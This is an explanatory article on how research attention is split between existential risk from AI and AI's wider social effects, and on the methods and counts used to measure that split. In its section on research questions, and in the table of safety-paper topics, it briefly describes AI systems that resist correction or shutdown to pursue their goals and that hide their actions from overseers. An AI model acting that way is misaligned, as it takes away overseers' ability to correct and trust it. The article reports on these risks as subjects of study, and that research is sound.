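# How research attention is divided between existential risk from AI and AI's wider effects on society

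## What counts as existential-risk research, and what counts as research on wider effects?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a comparably bad and permanent loss of humanity's future. Some researchers in computer science, philosophy and public policy study how that might happen and how to prevent it. Others study AI's effects on society short of such a catastrophe, including effects on jobs, inequality, fairness, privacy, the information people rely on and the distribution of power. People on both sides disagree about which work deserves more research attention, meaning more papers, researchers, money and citations. Measuring how that attention is divided requires a rule for deciding which study belongs where, and the familiar labels "AI safety" and "AI ethics" don't sort studies well.

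### Existential risk and global catastrophic risk

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) introduced the term by sorting risks according to how many people they affect and how badly. A car theft is personal and endurable, while a genocide is local but terminal for the people it destroys. Existential risks are both global and terminal, meaning that a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom classed a conventional world war, a major global recession and a Nazi-style Reich lasting ten years as endurable because humanity could eventually recover from them, though he added that endurable does not mean acceptable.

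In *The precipice*, Toby Ord (2020) defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This could happen through extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilization, or an inescapable dystopia.

Why not simply count extinction? Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that humanity will die out eventually in any case, if only with the heat death of the universe, so at most premature extinction can be the test. Even that leaves out futures that would be about as bad, such as a worldwide totalitarian regime that never ends. One of the definitions that Greaves develops uses extinction as a yardstick for everything else. Let E(now) be the expected value of the future as things stand, E(C) its expected value if some event C happens, and E(X) its expected value if humanity went painlessly extinct at once. Then C is an existential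 catastrophe when

E(now) − E(C) > α × [E(now) − E(X)]

where α is a large fraction below one. In words, the event destroys most of what extinction would destroy. The yardstick works only if premature extinction would be enormously bad, which some theories of ethics deny, as Greaves acknowledges.

Some definitions are narrower. The U.S. Code, in wording from December 2022, defines existential risk as only the potential for human extinction. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, also limit the term to extinction, because most of the debate about AI concerns extinction. They found that people on both sides of the debate used terms loosely. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who warns of existential risk from AI, appeared to use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" as synonyms. Joy Buolamwini, who criticizes the focus on existential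 risk, moved from lethal weapons to individual deaths to structural violence without distinguishing between them.

Global catastrophic risk is broader than existential risk. It is the risk of death or serious loss for a significant part of humanity, whether or not the damage is permanent. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar definition as the common one. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's people would be a global catastrophe, but it would be an existential one only if humanity never recovered.

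### The questions researchers ask

Most existential-risk research on AI concerns advanced AI, meaning systems that match or exceed people at most intellectual work or are now approaching that level. The threshold is not sharp. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, argued that AI could endanger humanity's survival without reaching human-level intelligence, though they judged the systems of 2020 too limited to do so.

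Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its makers or users did not intend. Misuse means that a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. Swoboda and colleagues describe how misalignment might lead to loss of control. People fail to specify exactly what they want. Whatever goal the system ends up with, staying switched on and gathering resources will help it reach that goal, so it resists when people try to correct it. If it has become far more capable than people by then, they cannot overcome its resistance.

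A researcher who works on existential risk might ask whether a supervisor can judge the answers of an AI system that knows more than the supervisor does, perhaps by watching two copies of the system debate. Another might ask whether a system that accepts shutdown in tests would still accept it once it had the means to refuse.

Research on wider effects covers AI's economic and social effects short of existential catastrophe. It includes studies of whether a hiring model rejects qualified women more often than equally qualified men, whether a stranger can extract private records from a chatbot's training data, and who loses or gains income when a company automates its clerical work. The harms that Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, collect from earlier work also include misinformation, excessive reliance on AI models and the energy used to train them. Research on benefits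 also counts, such as a study of whether AI tutoring helps schoolchildren.

### Why the labels mislead

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems reliable, controllable and aligned with human intentions, and much of it has little to do with extinction. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two large academic indexes for AI papers that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and added papers traced from 11 influential ones. They kept 383 of 2,783 candidates and sorted them by the risk they addressed. The largest of the eight groups dealt with noise and outliers, including models that fail when their training data is mislabelled. The smallest, "undesirable behavior", included work on whether an AI agent would let people correct it and on what an agent might do if it could modify its own code. That work is about as close to existential risk as their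 categories come.

The review probably understates the share of existential-risk research. "Robust" is a common word in machine learning, so the search drew in a lot of ordinary engineering. The search also ended in November 2023, captured few preprints and left out online forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that some communities hold much of their discussion. Still, many AI safety papers are about problems such as noisy data, so counting every AI safety paper as existential-risk research would overstate the share.

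Researchers also disagree about what "AI safety" should mean. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want the term to include every project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, giving bias and privacy the same standing as takeover by machines. They show that people in the field often use it more narrowly, for catastrophic risks from future systems. They argue for the broader definition partly on practical grounds, because a field's boundaries affect who reads whose work and whom governments consult as experts. That is a fair argument for bringing the communities together, but using their definition to count research would make the balance impossible to measure, because studies of biased face recognition and of AI takeover would both count as safety.

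AI ethics, by contrast, covers only part of the wider effects: fairness, accountability, transparency and social harms. A labour economist who estimates AI's effect on wages is studying one of the largest of the wider effects, but usually writes for other economists and belongs to neither the AI ethics nor the AI safety community. Some existential-risk research also comes from outside AI safety. Greaves, for example, is a philosopher working on how to define a catastrophe.

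A study's technique is also a poor guide to which kind of research it is. Interpretability researchers look inside an AI model to work out how it turns inputs into outputs. They may use the same tools to check whether a model deceives its overseers or whether a lending model relies on applicants' race. Critch and Krueger make a related point with self-driving cars. A method that keeps today's cars safe might help with far more powerful systems if it carries over to them, but it could give people false confidence if it doesn't.

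A better test is which harm a study's authors want to understand or prevent. But authors do not always state their aims, and they have sometimes had reasons not to.

### A short history

Fear that technology might end humanity grew with the first nuclear weapons, as Jehn and colleagues recount, but existential risk became a distinct research subject only in the 2000s. Bostrom already listed a "badly programmed superintelligence" among the ways the world might end, meaning an AI with an enormous intellectual advantage over people and the wrong goals. In the same paper, he complained that scholars had written more about the life-habits of the dung fly than about existential risks.

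That quip was not based on a count. In 2013, Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* provided one from Scopus, an index of academic publications. Papers on dung beetles, snowboarding and Star Trek each outnumbered papers on human extinction. The count covered extinction from any cause, with no separate figure for AI, and a search for a phrase misses relevant work that never uses it. For example, a paper on the climate after a nuclear war need not mention extinction. Jehn and colleagues likewise warn that the literature relevant to these risks is much larger than the set of papers that use the terms they searched for, "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk".

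Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the subject of existential risk from AI to a wide readership in 2014, and several technical research agendas for AI safety followed. Yet in June 2020 Critch and Krueger wrote that they knew of no technical agenda that explicitly discussed this risk at length, even though one they reviewed was titled *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. They acknowledged a large body of informal and non-technical writing on the subject.

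They offered four explanations. Existential safety involves so many people, present and future, that a single researcher can hardly take it on. Computer scientists had no habit of writing about the possible harms of their work. Science fiction had made the topic embarrassing for some academics. And most of the relevant research also served smaller, present-day problems, so authors tended to present it as work on those problems. As a result, some research useful against existential risk carried no sign of it in the title or abstract, which makes it hard to count.

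The dispute over priorities reached a wide audience in 2023. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced that prominent scientists and executives had signed a one-sentence statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, also called it crucial to address the harms AI was already causing.

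Critics were not reassured. The following month, the AI researcher Timnit Gebru questioned how much serious attention such worries deserved. Others argued that talk of extinction drew attention from present harms, which is known as the distraction argument. Swoboda and colleagues observed that the critics had made their case mainly in interviews, opinion pieces and social media, with very few scholarly papers. Counting papers therefore misses much of the critics' side of the debate.

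### Three cases that are hard to classify

AI-aided bioweapons are a form of misuse. Swoboda and colleagues describe the worry that AI could help design deadlier pathogens and guide people without expert training through making them. If extinction is the only test, research on these weapons counts as existential-risk research when the attack it considers could kill everyone. Bostrom and Ord would also count research on attacks that could permanently end civilization. An engineered pandemic that killed a hundred million people and then ended would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one, and a small local attack would be neither. But a study can test how much a chatbot helps a novice in the laboratory without estimating how many people would die, so two careful readers could classify it differently.

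Whether extreme concentration of power counts as an existential risk depends on how long it lasts. Bostrom imagined a small group that controls the first superintelligence and uses it to impose its own values on the world permanently. For Bostrom this is an existential catastrophe, and for Ord it is an inescapable dystopia. Under the U.S. Code it is not an existential risk, because people survive, though it could well be a global catastrophic risk. Jehn and colleagues are less strict about time and give a "long-lasting" global dictatorship as an example of existential risk.

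Greaves tests the definitions with a regime that people have about a 1% chance of overthrowing. Expected value is a better measure of humanity's "potential" in this case than the best future still possible. If life under the regime is worth nothing and its overthrow would restore everything, the expected loss is 99%, so the takeover counts as existential. Judged by the best future still possible, humanity would have lost nothing, which seems absurd. A handful of companies dominating the AI market for twenty years, however, would be a wider effect. Harding and Kirk-Giannini list private concentration of power among the established concerns of researchers on fairness and accountability.

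Mass unemployment looks like the easiest of the three to classify. It falls outside every definition of existential risk because people survive it, and Bostrom considered even major global recessions endurable. It could still be a global catastrophe if it significantly reduced well-being worldwide. But Critch and Krueger include the economic displacement of humans among the hazardous social conditions that could raise the risk of extinction, so unemployment could cause an existential catastrophe without being one itself. Some researchers go further and argue that many social harms could add up to an existential catastrophe without any single sudden event, which they call accumulative existential risk. On that view, a study of lost jobs could be existential-risk research if its authors had that outcome in mind.

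## How can research attention be measured?

Besides a rule for sorting studies, measuring research attention requires choosing what to count and what to compare it with. These choices can make the same body of work look tiny or substantial.

### Units, numerators and denominators

In an invented corpus (a set of documents to count) of 1,000 papers on AI, 40 are about AI safety, including four about human extinction. Another 100 are about AI's wider effects, and the remaining 860 are about building or applying AI. Safety research makes up 4% of the corpus and extinction research 0.4%. There is one safety paper for every 2.5 papers on wider effects, and one extinction paper for every 25. Extinction papers make up 10% of the safety papers.

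All of these figures are correct, but writers will tend to quote the one that suits their view, such as 0.4% if they think existential risk is neglected or 1 to 2.5 if they think it crowds out other concerns. The ratio of 1 to 2.5 is misleading as a comparison of existential risk with wider effects, because 36 of the 40 safety papers are not about extinction.

The total used to calculate a subject's share of papers also changes over time. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) classified papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. The total rose from 6,946 papers in 2020 to 20,160 in 2025, so a subject needed nearly three times as many papers to keep the same share.

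How much research counts as AI safety depends on the definition. Published definitions differ widely, and neither of the two described here isolates existential risk. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, uses a deliberately broad definition that includes robustness, explainability and unwanted bias, but ordinarily leaves out research agendas, most policy research and indirect effects such as AI destabilizing governments. It would count a study of a biased lending model as safety research, but probably not Critch and Krueger's survey of research directions for preventing extinction. Silva's narrower definition covers work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. It puts most work on social bias under ethics and the robustness of ordinary models in a separate category.

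Papers are the easiest unit to count, but a paper that took three years counts the same as one that took a month. Citations give some idea of how much other researchers use the work, but they take years to build up, which makes a young field look small. The two measures can differ considerably. According to ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, about 2% of AI articles from 2018 to 2023 were about safety, and these averaged 28 citations each, compared with 16 for AI articles overall. Safety articles therefore received about 3.5% of the citations.

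Counting researchers requires a rule for part-timers, since ten people who each spend a tenth of their time on a subject equal one full-time researcher. Spending can distort comparisons because one experiment on a large model can cost more in computing than a philosopher earns in a year. Still, someone deciding where an extra researcher or dollar would do the most good needs to know how many people and how much money each area has. Paper counts better show what a field publishes.

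### Finding and sorting the papers

The simplest method is to search a database for words. Jehn and colleagues searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, for the phrases "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk", and found 3,437 documents. Some of these used "existential risk" to mean the danger an illness poses to a patient. After sorting and reading the documents, the researchers kept 1,105.

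Searching for more words finds more relevant papers, but also more irrelevant ones. For *Accumulating Evidence Using Crowdsourcing and Machine Learning* (2024), Shackelford, Kemp and colleagues searched the Scopus index for 29 words and phrases, including "doom", "human survival" and "end of the world". Volunteers read 10,001 of the results, of which 23% were relevant according to at least one reader. Words with several meanings also bring in irrelevant papers. Silva points out that "alignment" can refer to human values or to lining up two images, and that "bias" can be social or statistical.

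Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, selected papers using 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model discard those that did not fit. They scored each remaining paper by the share of its keyword matches that came from the safety list, and classed any paper scoring between 0 and 1 as "mixed". A paper with three safety matches and one ethics match, for example, scores 0.75. Because the score reflects vocabulary, a paper on fairness that mentions "robustness" in passing could be classed as mixed.

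A classifier is a program that sorts papers into categories, usually after being trained on papers that people have already labelled. With enough examples, it can find papers that a keyword search misses because they never use the expected terms. ETO's *Documentation* describes how one was built for AI safety. Staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each as relevant or not. They then wrote 83 simple rules, most of which matched keywords or dates, used the rules to label a larger set roughly, and trained a statistical model on those rough labels. When they checked the model against human labels, 73.1% of the articles it flagged were relevant (its precision), and it found 79.8% of the relevant ones (its recall). A classifier built this way can miss new subjects whose vocabulary appears in none of the rules. It also reproduces any inconsistencies in how people labelled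 its examples. Other researchers who independently labelled 256 of the articles agreed with the first reader 75% of the time.

Language models need far fewer labelled examples, because the researcher can write the definition into the instructions. Silva had one model screen the title and abstract of all 69,290 papers and keep any that might be about safety or ethics. A second model then checked those papers against longer instructions and dropped the ones that dealt with the subject only in passing. This second step cut the number of safety papers from 3,172 to 2,182, so a count taken after the first step would have been 45% higher.

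Silva tested the labels by having a model from another company label samples of the papers. The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether to keep a paper at the first stage, and 85% of the time on whether safety or ethics was more than a side note. On the second question, however, Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was low partly because most papers fell in one category, and a measure less sensitive to that imbalance gave 0.79. One of the study's authors then labelled every paper on which the models disagreed and agreed with the study's original label in 96 of 131 cases. This supports the study's labels where the models disagreed, but nobody checked for errors that both models made.

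People can also be too ready to agree with a model. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, had a language model score how far each of 3,536 safety and ethics papers engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas. The model's agreement with their own scores for 272 of the papers (kappa) was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combination. They then read the model's explanations wherever the scores differed and changed their own scores if the explanations convinced them. This raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62, but the revised figures are not an independent check of the model.

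They ran their model on the full texts. Most studies of this kind use only titles and abstracts, so they miss papers that discuss loss of control only in their later pages.

Bibliographic coupling groups papers by the references they share rather than the words they use. Two papers that cite many of the same works are probably related, even if their terminology differs. Jehn and colleagues gave rare references more weight. If 50 papers in the dataset cite a book, it adds only 1/50 to the link between any two of them, while a reference that only those two cite adds 1/2. A clustering program then formed groups from the links, and the researchers read titles and abstracts to name each group and voted to exclude the irrelevant ones.

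Their AI group still contained papers on near-term harms, the ethics of digital minds, and why fears of existential risk from AI are exaggerated, so its size is not a count of existential-risk papers. Because they began with a keyword search, coupling could sort or remove papers but not add any that the search had missed. The method is also of little use for forum posts and other writing without a formal reference list.

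Researchers judge the other methods against hand coding, in which people read each paper and assign it to a category. Hand coding is slow, and the readers disagree. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge has a bibliography built by Shackelford and colleagues. CSER asks readers to accept a paper only if it is explicitly about the possibility, probability, impact or management of an existential or global catastrophic risk. The paper doesn't have to use those terms, but it must do more than mention such a risk in passing.

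Even with written criteria, the 51 volunteers often disagreed about which papers were relevant. At least two people read each of 5,961 papers. At least one reader judged 1,722 of them relevant, but two or more readers did so for only 628. Requiring two votes instead of one therefore lowers the relevant share from 29% to 11%. Among the papers with at least one vote in favour, average agreement was 56%. Shackelford and colleagues found significantly higher agreement on papers about AI, so counts of those papers alone may be somewhat more reliable.

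### Work that never enters the corpus

The databases used to find papers leave out some research before anyone sorts it by topic. Scopus holds mostly journal articles and few books. ETO's collection excludes unpublished research by companies and armed forces, lacks many journals published only in China, and may be substantially incomplete for the most recent two years. An apparent decline in those years may only mean that some papers have not been added yet.

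Forum posts and laboratory reports make research on existential risk especially hard to measure, because AI safety researchers often publish new work there first. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh therefore added preprints (papers posted before peer review) from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers to their collection. This recovers many laboratory papers but not forum discussions. The collection contains 1,780 safety papers and 1,775 ethics papers, but these totals don't show which field is larger because they depend on the sources chosen. The ethics papers came from two conferences, and the safety papers came from an earlier review and the 35 websites.

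A database's rules can change during the period being studied. On 31 October 2025, the preprint server arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* (2025) that its computer science section would accept review articles and position papers only after peer review at a journal or conference. Much of the argument over AI's risks appears in position papers, so a fall in their number on arXiv after that date could reflect the new rule rather than a loss of interest.

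These gaps affect both kinds of research. A search of computer science conferences leaves out existential-risk work on forums, but also labour economics, law and most books on AI and society. Without a count of the missing work, nobody can say which kind the search underrepresents.

### Why rare categories are hard to count

A classifier that is right 98% of the time can still be badly wrong about a small category. Suppose that 2% of papers belong to the category. The classifier has a sensitivity (also called recall) of 0.85, so it flags 85% of the papers that belong. Its specificity is 0.98, so it leaves out 98% of the papers that don't.

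Suppose a classifier is run on 10,000 papers, of which 200 belong to the topic being measured. It correctly flags 170 of those 200, but it also wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,800, or 196 papers. Only 46% of the 366 flagged papers therefore belong to the topic, and the observed share is 3.66%, nearly twice the true share of 2%.

If p is the true share, q the observed share, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity, then

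q = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

The first term is the papers correctly flagged and the second is the false alarms. Solving for p gives the correction

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

and in the example

p = (0.0366 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0166 / 0.83 = 0.02

which recovers the true 2%. Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who published it in 1978 for disease screening. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to labels from language models. They show that the raw share is too high whenever the true share is below (1 − Sp) / (2 − Se − Sp), and too low above that. With the error rates used here the crossover is about 12%, so any category smaller than that looks bigger than it is.

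The same classifier performs very differently as the category gets rarer:

| True share | Observed share | Flagged papers that belong |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 26.9% | 95% |
| 2% | 3.66% | 46% |
| 0.2% | 2.17% | 8% |

If the true share were 0.2%, half the extinction share in the invented corpus, the observed share would be almost eleven times too high. Raw counts can also understate growth. If the true share rose tenfold, from 0.2% to 2%, the observed share would rise by only about 70%.

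The correction still works at 0.2% if the error rates are known exactly, but in practice researchers have to estimate them from a hand-labelled sample. If they put the specificity at 0.979 when it is really 0.98, the corrected share for the 2% category is 1.9%, a negligible error. For the 0.2% category it is 0.08%, less than half the true share. An estimate of 0.981 gives 0.32%, and one of 0.975 gives an impossible negative share. To reduce the standard error of the specificity to a tenth of a percentage point, people would have to label about 19,600 papers that are outside the category. Estimating the sensitivity is laborious too, because a random sample of 1,000 papers would contain only about two that are in the category.

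A small sample can make a corrected estimate very uncertain, as a medical example shows. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues corrected the results of a rapid HIV test in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. Of 225 pregnant participants, 12 (5.3%) had tested positive. The corrected share was 2.4%, but its standard error was 3.7 percentage points, so the data were compatible with almost no infections or with several times the corrected share. Most of that uncertainty came from estimating the test's specificity on only 32 people without HIV.

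The error rates must also hold for the papers under study, and they often won't if the test papers came from a different source. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns that error rates from a convenience sample can make the correction inaccurate, and recommends drawing the test sample by the same random method as the main sample. ETO's 73.1% precision was measured on a pool that combined articles staff had already picked as possibly relevant with other AI articles. If safety articles are rarer in AI research as a whole than in that pool, ETO's precision across the field will be lower.

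CSER's existential-risk classifier shows the difficulty with real papers. *Machine Learning* reports results for the classifier at three settings. The most inclusive setting flagged 1,133 papers, of which about 238 were probably relevant, and the strictest flagged 162, of which about 68 were probably relevant. Dividing the number of relevant papers found by the recall, the share of all relevant papers that the classifier finds, should give the same total at every setting. The results are about 250 for the most inclusive setting, 195 for the middle one and 135 for the strictest. At least some of the error rates must therefore be wrong for the new papers, and CSER cautions that the classifier is unlikely to perform on them as it did in testing.

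For a very rare category, it is safer to use the classifier only as a first screen and have people read everything it flags. In the 0.2% example, readers would read the 217 flagged papers out of 10,000 and find the 17 that belong. Dividing 17 by the sensitivity of 0.85 gives 20, the true number. The false alarms add reading time but do not distort the result. Readers still have to agree on what belongs, and the formula cannot resolve their disagreements, because sensitivity and specificity are defined only if each paper has a right answer.

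### What no count captures

Even a perfect count of papers would give careless and careful work equal weight. Citation counts partly address this, but critics also cite the work they attack, and a report that changes a law may have few academic readers. Jehn and colleagues used citation counts and OpenAlex's relevance scores to find the most prominent works on existential risk, while acknowledging that no unified measure of impact exists.

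The number of papers on a problem also doesn't measure how much they help to solve it. Silva points out that a paper that names racism against Black people may not address it adequately, and that its proposed solution may not improve anyone's life. Similarly, in research on existential risk, a technique for controlling AI systems may work in the laboratory but fail on more capable systems. Some safety techniques also make AI products more useful, which could speed up the development that worries their authors. Finding out whether research reduces a risk requires tracking how its results are used and comparing what happened with what would have happened without them. This is difficult but possible for bias in a lending model. Researchers can test safeguards against extinction in experiments, but they can never observe how many catastrophes those safeguards prevent.

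## How much research addresses existential risk from AI?

Four published counts are relevant to this question, but none isolates research on existential risk from AI. They suggest a range from about 40 to more than 9,000 publications a year. The low figure covers documents about AI that use the term "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk", and the high one covers AI safety, defined very broadly.

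### Research that names the risk

The closest available figure to a direct count comes from Jehn and colleagues, who searched OpenAlex and narrowed 3,437 documents to 1,105. They downloaded the records in July 2024, so 2023 is the last full year. The set contains about 10 documents from 2010 and more than 150 from 2023. Output dipped in 2020, perhaps because researchers turned to COVID-19. The bibliography that Shackelford and colleagues built shows a similar overall trend, so the search terms probably don't explain the growth.

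These documents cover every kind of hazard. AI is the largest of the ten groups, followed closely by climate change. The others include pandemics, governance, and food supplies after a global disaster. In a summary of the review, Jehn and colleagues put AI at about a quarter of each year's publications. At 150 documents a year, that is roughly 38.

That figure is approximate. The AI group includes a model of an arms race in which rival teams give up safety for speed, a study of military AI as an existential risk, and the papers on near-term harms and digital minds mentioned earlier. But papers in the groups on risk management and pandemics also discuss dangers from AI. Jehn and colleagues add that the yearly totals still contain some irrelevant documents and some that mention these risks only in passing.

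### AI safety across the research literature

ETO's count is far larger, at about 45,000 articles on AI safety from 2018 to 2023, or roughly 2% of all AI research. Yearly output grew by 312% over the period. ETO includes any article about making AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real use. A method for keeping an image classifier accurate on blurry photographs would qualify.

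An earlier edition, ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, lists prominent topics including data poisoning (corrupting the examples a model learns from), algorithmic fairness, gender bias, explainable machine learning, and detecting inputs unlike anything in the training data. Very little of this concerns extinction. ETO's definition also excludes most policy papers and research agendas, so its total is not a strict upper limit on existential-risk research.

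Newer ETO data, covering 2019 to 2024, imply that about 3% of AI research articles were on safety. ETO lists 11,829 safety articles with at least one author at a US organisation, or 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles worldwide. For AI research as a whole, it lists 459,932 articles with an author at a Chinese organisation, or 25% of the total, which implies about 1.84 million. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports that nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine made up roughly 10% of AI research, which implies a similar total of a little under 2 million.

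The rise from 2% to 3% is probably smaller than it looks. ETO described safety research as 2% of AI research from 2017 to 2022, but the share was 2.5% by its own counts. It reported about 30,000 safety articles for those years, and its *The state of global AI research* gives about 1.2 million AI articles. ETO has also changed the database and how it classifies research fields since then. Still, safety research has been growing faster than the rest of the field. ETO found that the yearly output of safety research rose by 315% from 2017 to 2022, while that of AI research as a whole more than doubled. From 2019 to 2024, output grew by 66% for safety articles with a US author, compared with 35% for all AI articles with a US author. For China, the figures were 365% and 119%.

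### Growth at the main machine-learning conferences

The share has grown much faster at the most selective conferences. A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, covers all 55,794 papers accepted from 2019 onwards at three leading conferences: the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). A language model sorted the papers into four classes based on their titles and abstracts. The safety class covers misalignment and the risks of the most advanced models. The other three cover truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities.

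| Year | Safety's share | Papers on safety | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The model classified 2,328 papers as safety papers over the whole period, or 4.2% of the total. The yearly number of safety papers rose 111-fold, partly because the conferences grew, and their share of all papers rose about 25-fold. The 2026 figures leave out NeurIPS, but adding it would probably not change the share much, because the three conferences have had similar shares. The post gives no total for ethics and fairness papers, so its figures can't be used to compare the amount of safety research with research on AI's wider effects.

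Silva found nearly the same growth using different language models and a similar definition. The share of papers on safety rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025 across ten conferences, compared with a rise from 0.7% to 6.1% in the LessWrong post. The two studies are not fully independent, since ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS supplied 59% of Silva's papers. Classifier error is unlikely to account for the rise. Even if all nine safety papers from 2019 were false positives, the classifier would have wrongly flagged only 0.3% of that year's papers, and its error rate would have had to rise more than twentyfold to produce the 8.3% figure.

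The share nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. ChatGPT had come out in late 2022, and much of machine learning research soon turned to language models. ETO counted more than 130,000 English-language articles on large language models from 2019 to 2024, with yearly output up 886%. Researchers who work on these models often study how to make them follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests, and a classifier designed to find work on advanced AI will tend to include such papers. Some of the growth in the share therefore reflects a change in the technology people study, and not necessarily more concern about extinction.

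Another part may come from researchers moving their work to more prestigious venues. The post covers only the main conferences, not the smaller workshops held alongside them. The Future of Life Institute's *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (2019) lists 35 accepted papers at one workshop on safe machine learning, five of them on long-term safety or value alignment. That is more than half the number of safety papers the classifier found at all three main conferences that year.

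### Why 2% and 8.3% do not conflict

Most of the gap arises because the figures cover different years. ETO's 2% is an average for 2018 to 2023, before most of the rise at the conferences, while 8.3% is for 2026 alone. From 2019 to 2024, 585 of the 31,566 papers the three conferences accepted (1.9%) were about safety, less than ETO's 3% for the same years.

ETO's share is higher for those years partly because its definition is broader. It includes unwanted bias and much of the research on reliability and explainability that the LessWrong post puts in other classes. More than 585 of the conference papers would almost certainly count as safety papers under ETO's definition.

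The two studies also compare safety research with very different totals. ETO's 1.84 million AI articles include much applied work. State Grid Corporation of China, an electricity company, published 1,834 of the articles. Engineers who use AI to predict demand for electricity have little reason to write about alignment, so their articles lower the share that is about safety. The conferences, by contrast, specialise in new machine-learning methods and accept 20 to 30% of submissions.

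The share also varies by country. By ETO's figures, safety accounts for about 4.5% of AI articles with a US author but only 1.5% of those with a Chinese author. A set of papers with more American research will therefore tend to show a higher share, even if the definition stays the same.

Finally, the conferences publish only a small part of the whole literature. Their 585 safety papers equal about 1% of ETO's 56,000, so safety research could become common at ICLR while its share of all AI research barely changed. The conference figures are better for learning what leading machine-learning researchers work on, while ETO's are better for AI research as a whole, as long as the reader remembers how much they include.

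### What the safety papers are about

Interpretability and alignment training make up nearly half of the conference safety papers:

| Subject | What researchers try to do | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Work out what happens inside a model | 657 | 28% |
| Alignment training | Train a model to act as people intend | 457 | 20% |
| Adversarial robustness | Make models withstand inputs designed to fool them | 298 | 13% |
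| Red-teaming | Attack a model to find its weaknesses | 286 | 12% |
| Safeguards | Stop a model from giving harmful help | 199 | 9% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervise systems that may know more than their supervisors | 164 | 7% |
| Eleven other subjects | | 267 | 11% |

The subjects most closely tied to catastrophe are among those with the fewest papers. The model put 55 papers under tests for dangerous capabilities and 34 under scheming and deception, in which an AI system hides its actions from the people overseeing it. Only nine were about control, which seeks to keep people safe even from an AI system that is working against them. Five were about "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the problem, and three were about biological risk. The remaining papers covered monitoring (53), systems of several AI agents (45), the mathematical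 theory of goal-directed systems, or "agent foundations" (27), policy and governance (26), strategy and forecasting (8) and the welfare of AI systems (2).

The papers behind the 8.3% cover a different mix of subjects from those published in 2020. Adversarial robustness was the largest subject from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Research on monitoring, scheming and tests for dangerous capabilities grew from almost nothing.

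The peer-reviewed literature up to November 2023 was even further from existential risk. In the 383 papers that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed, the most common concern was noise and outliers, followed by lack of monitoring (including models whose workings nobody understands) and systems built to the wrong requirements. Failures of control came fourth, ahead of unsafe trial and error by learning agents, deliberate attacks, changing conditions, and undesirable behaviour. Failures of control included goals that conflict with what people want, so papers relevant to existential risk were not confined to the smallest group.

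Papers that discussed existential risk directly were in that last group and offered theoretical arguments about how a malevolent or superintelligent AI might arise and how people might contain it. Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, called the share of the 383 papers dealing explicitly with extinction "very small". About two-thirds of the papers proposed or tested practical ways to reduce risks. Some of those methods might also help against an existential catastrophe, but the papers seldom stated that as their purpose.

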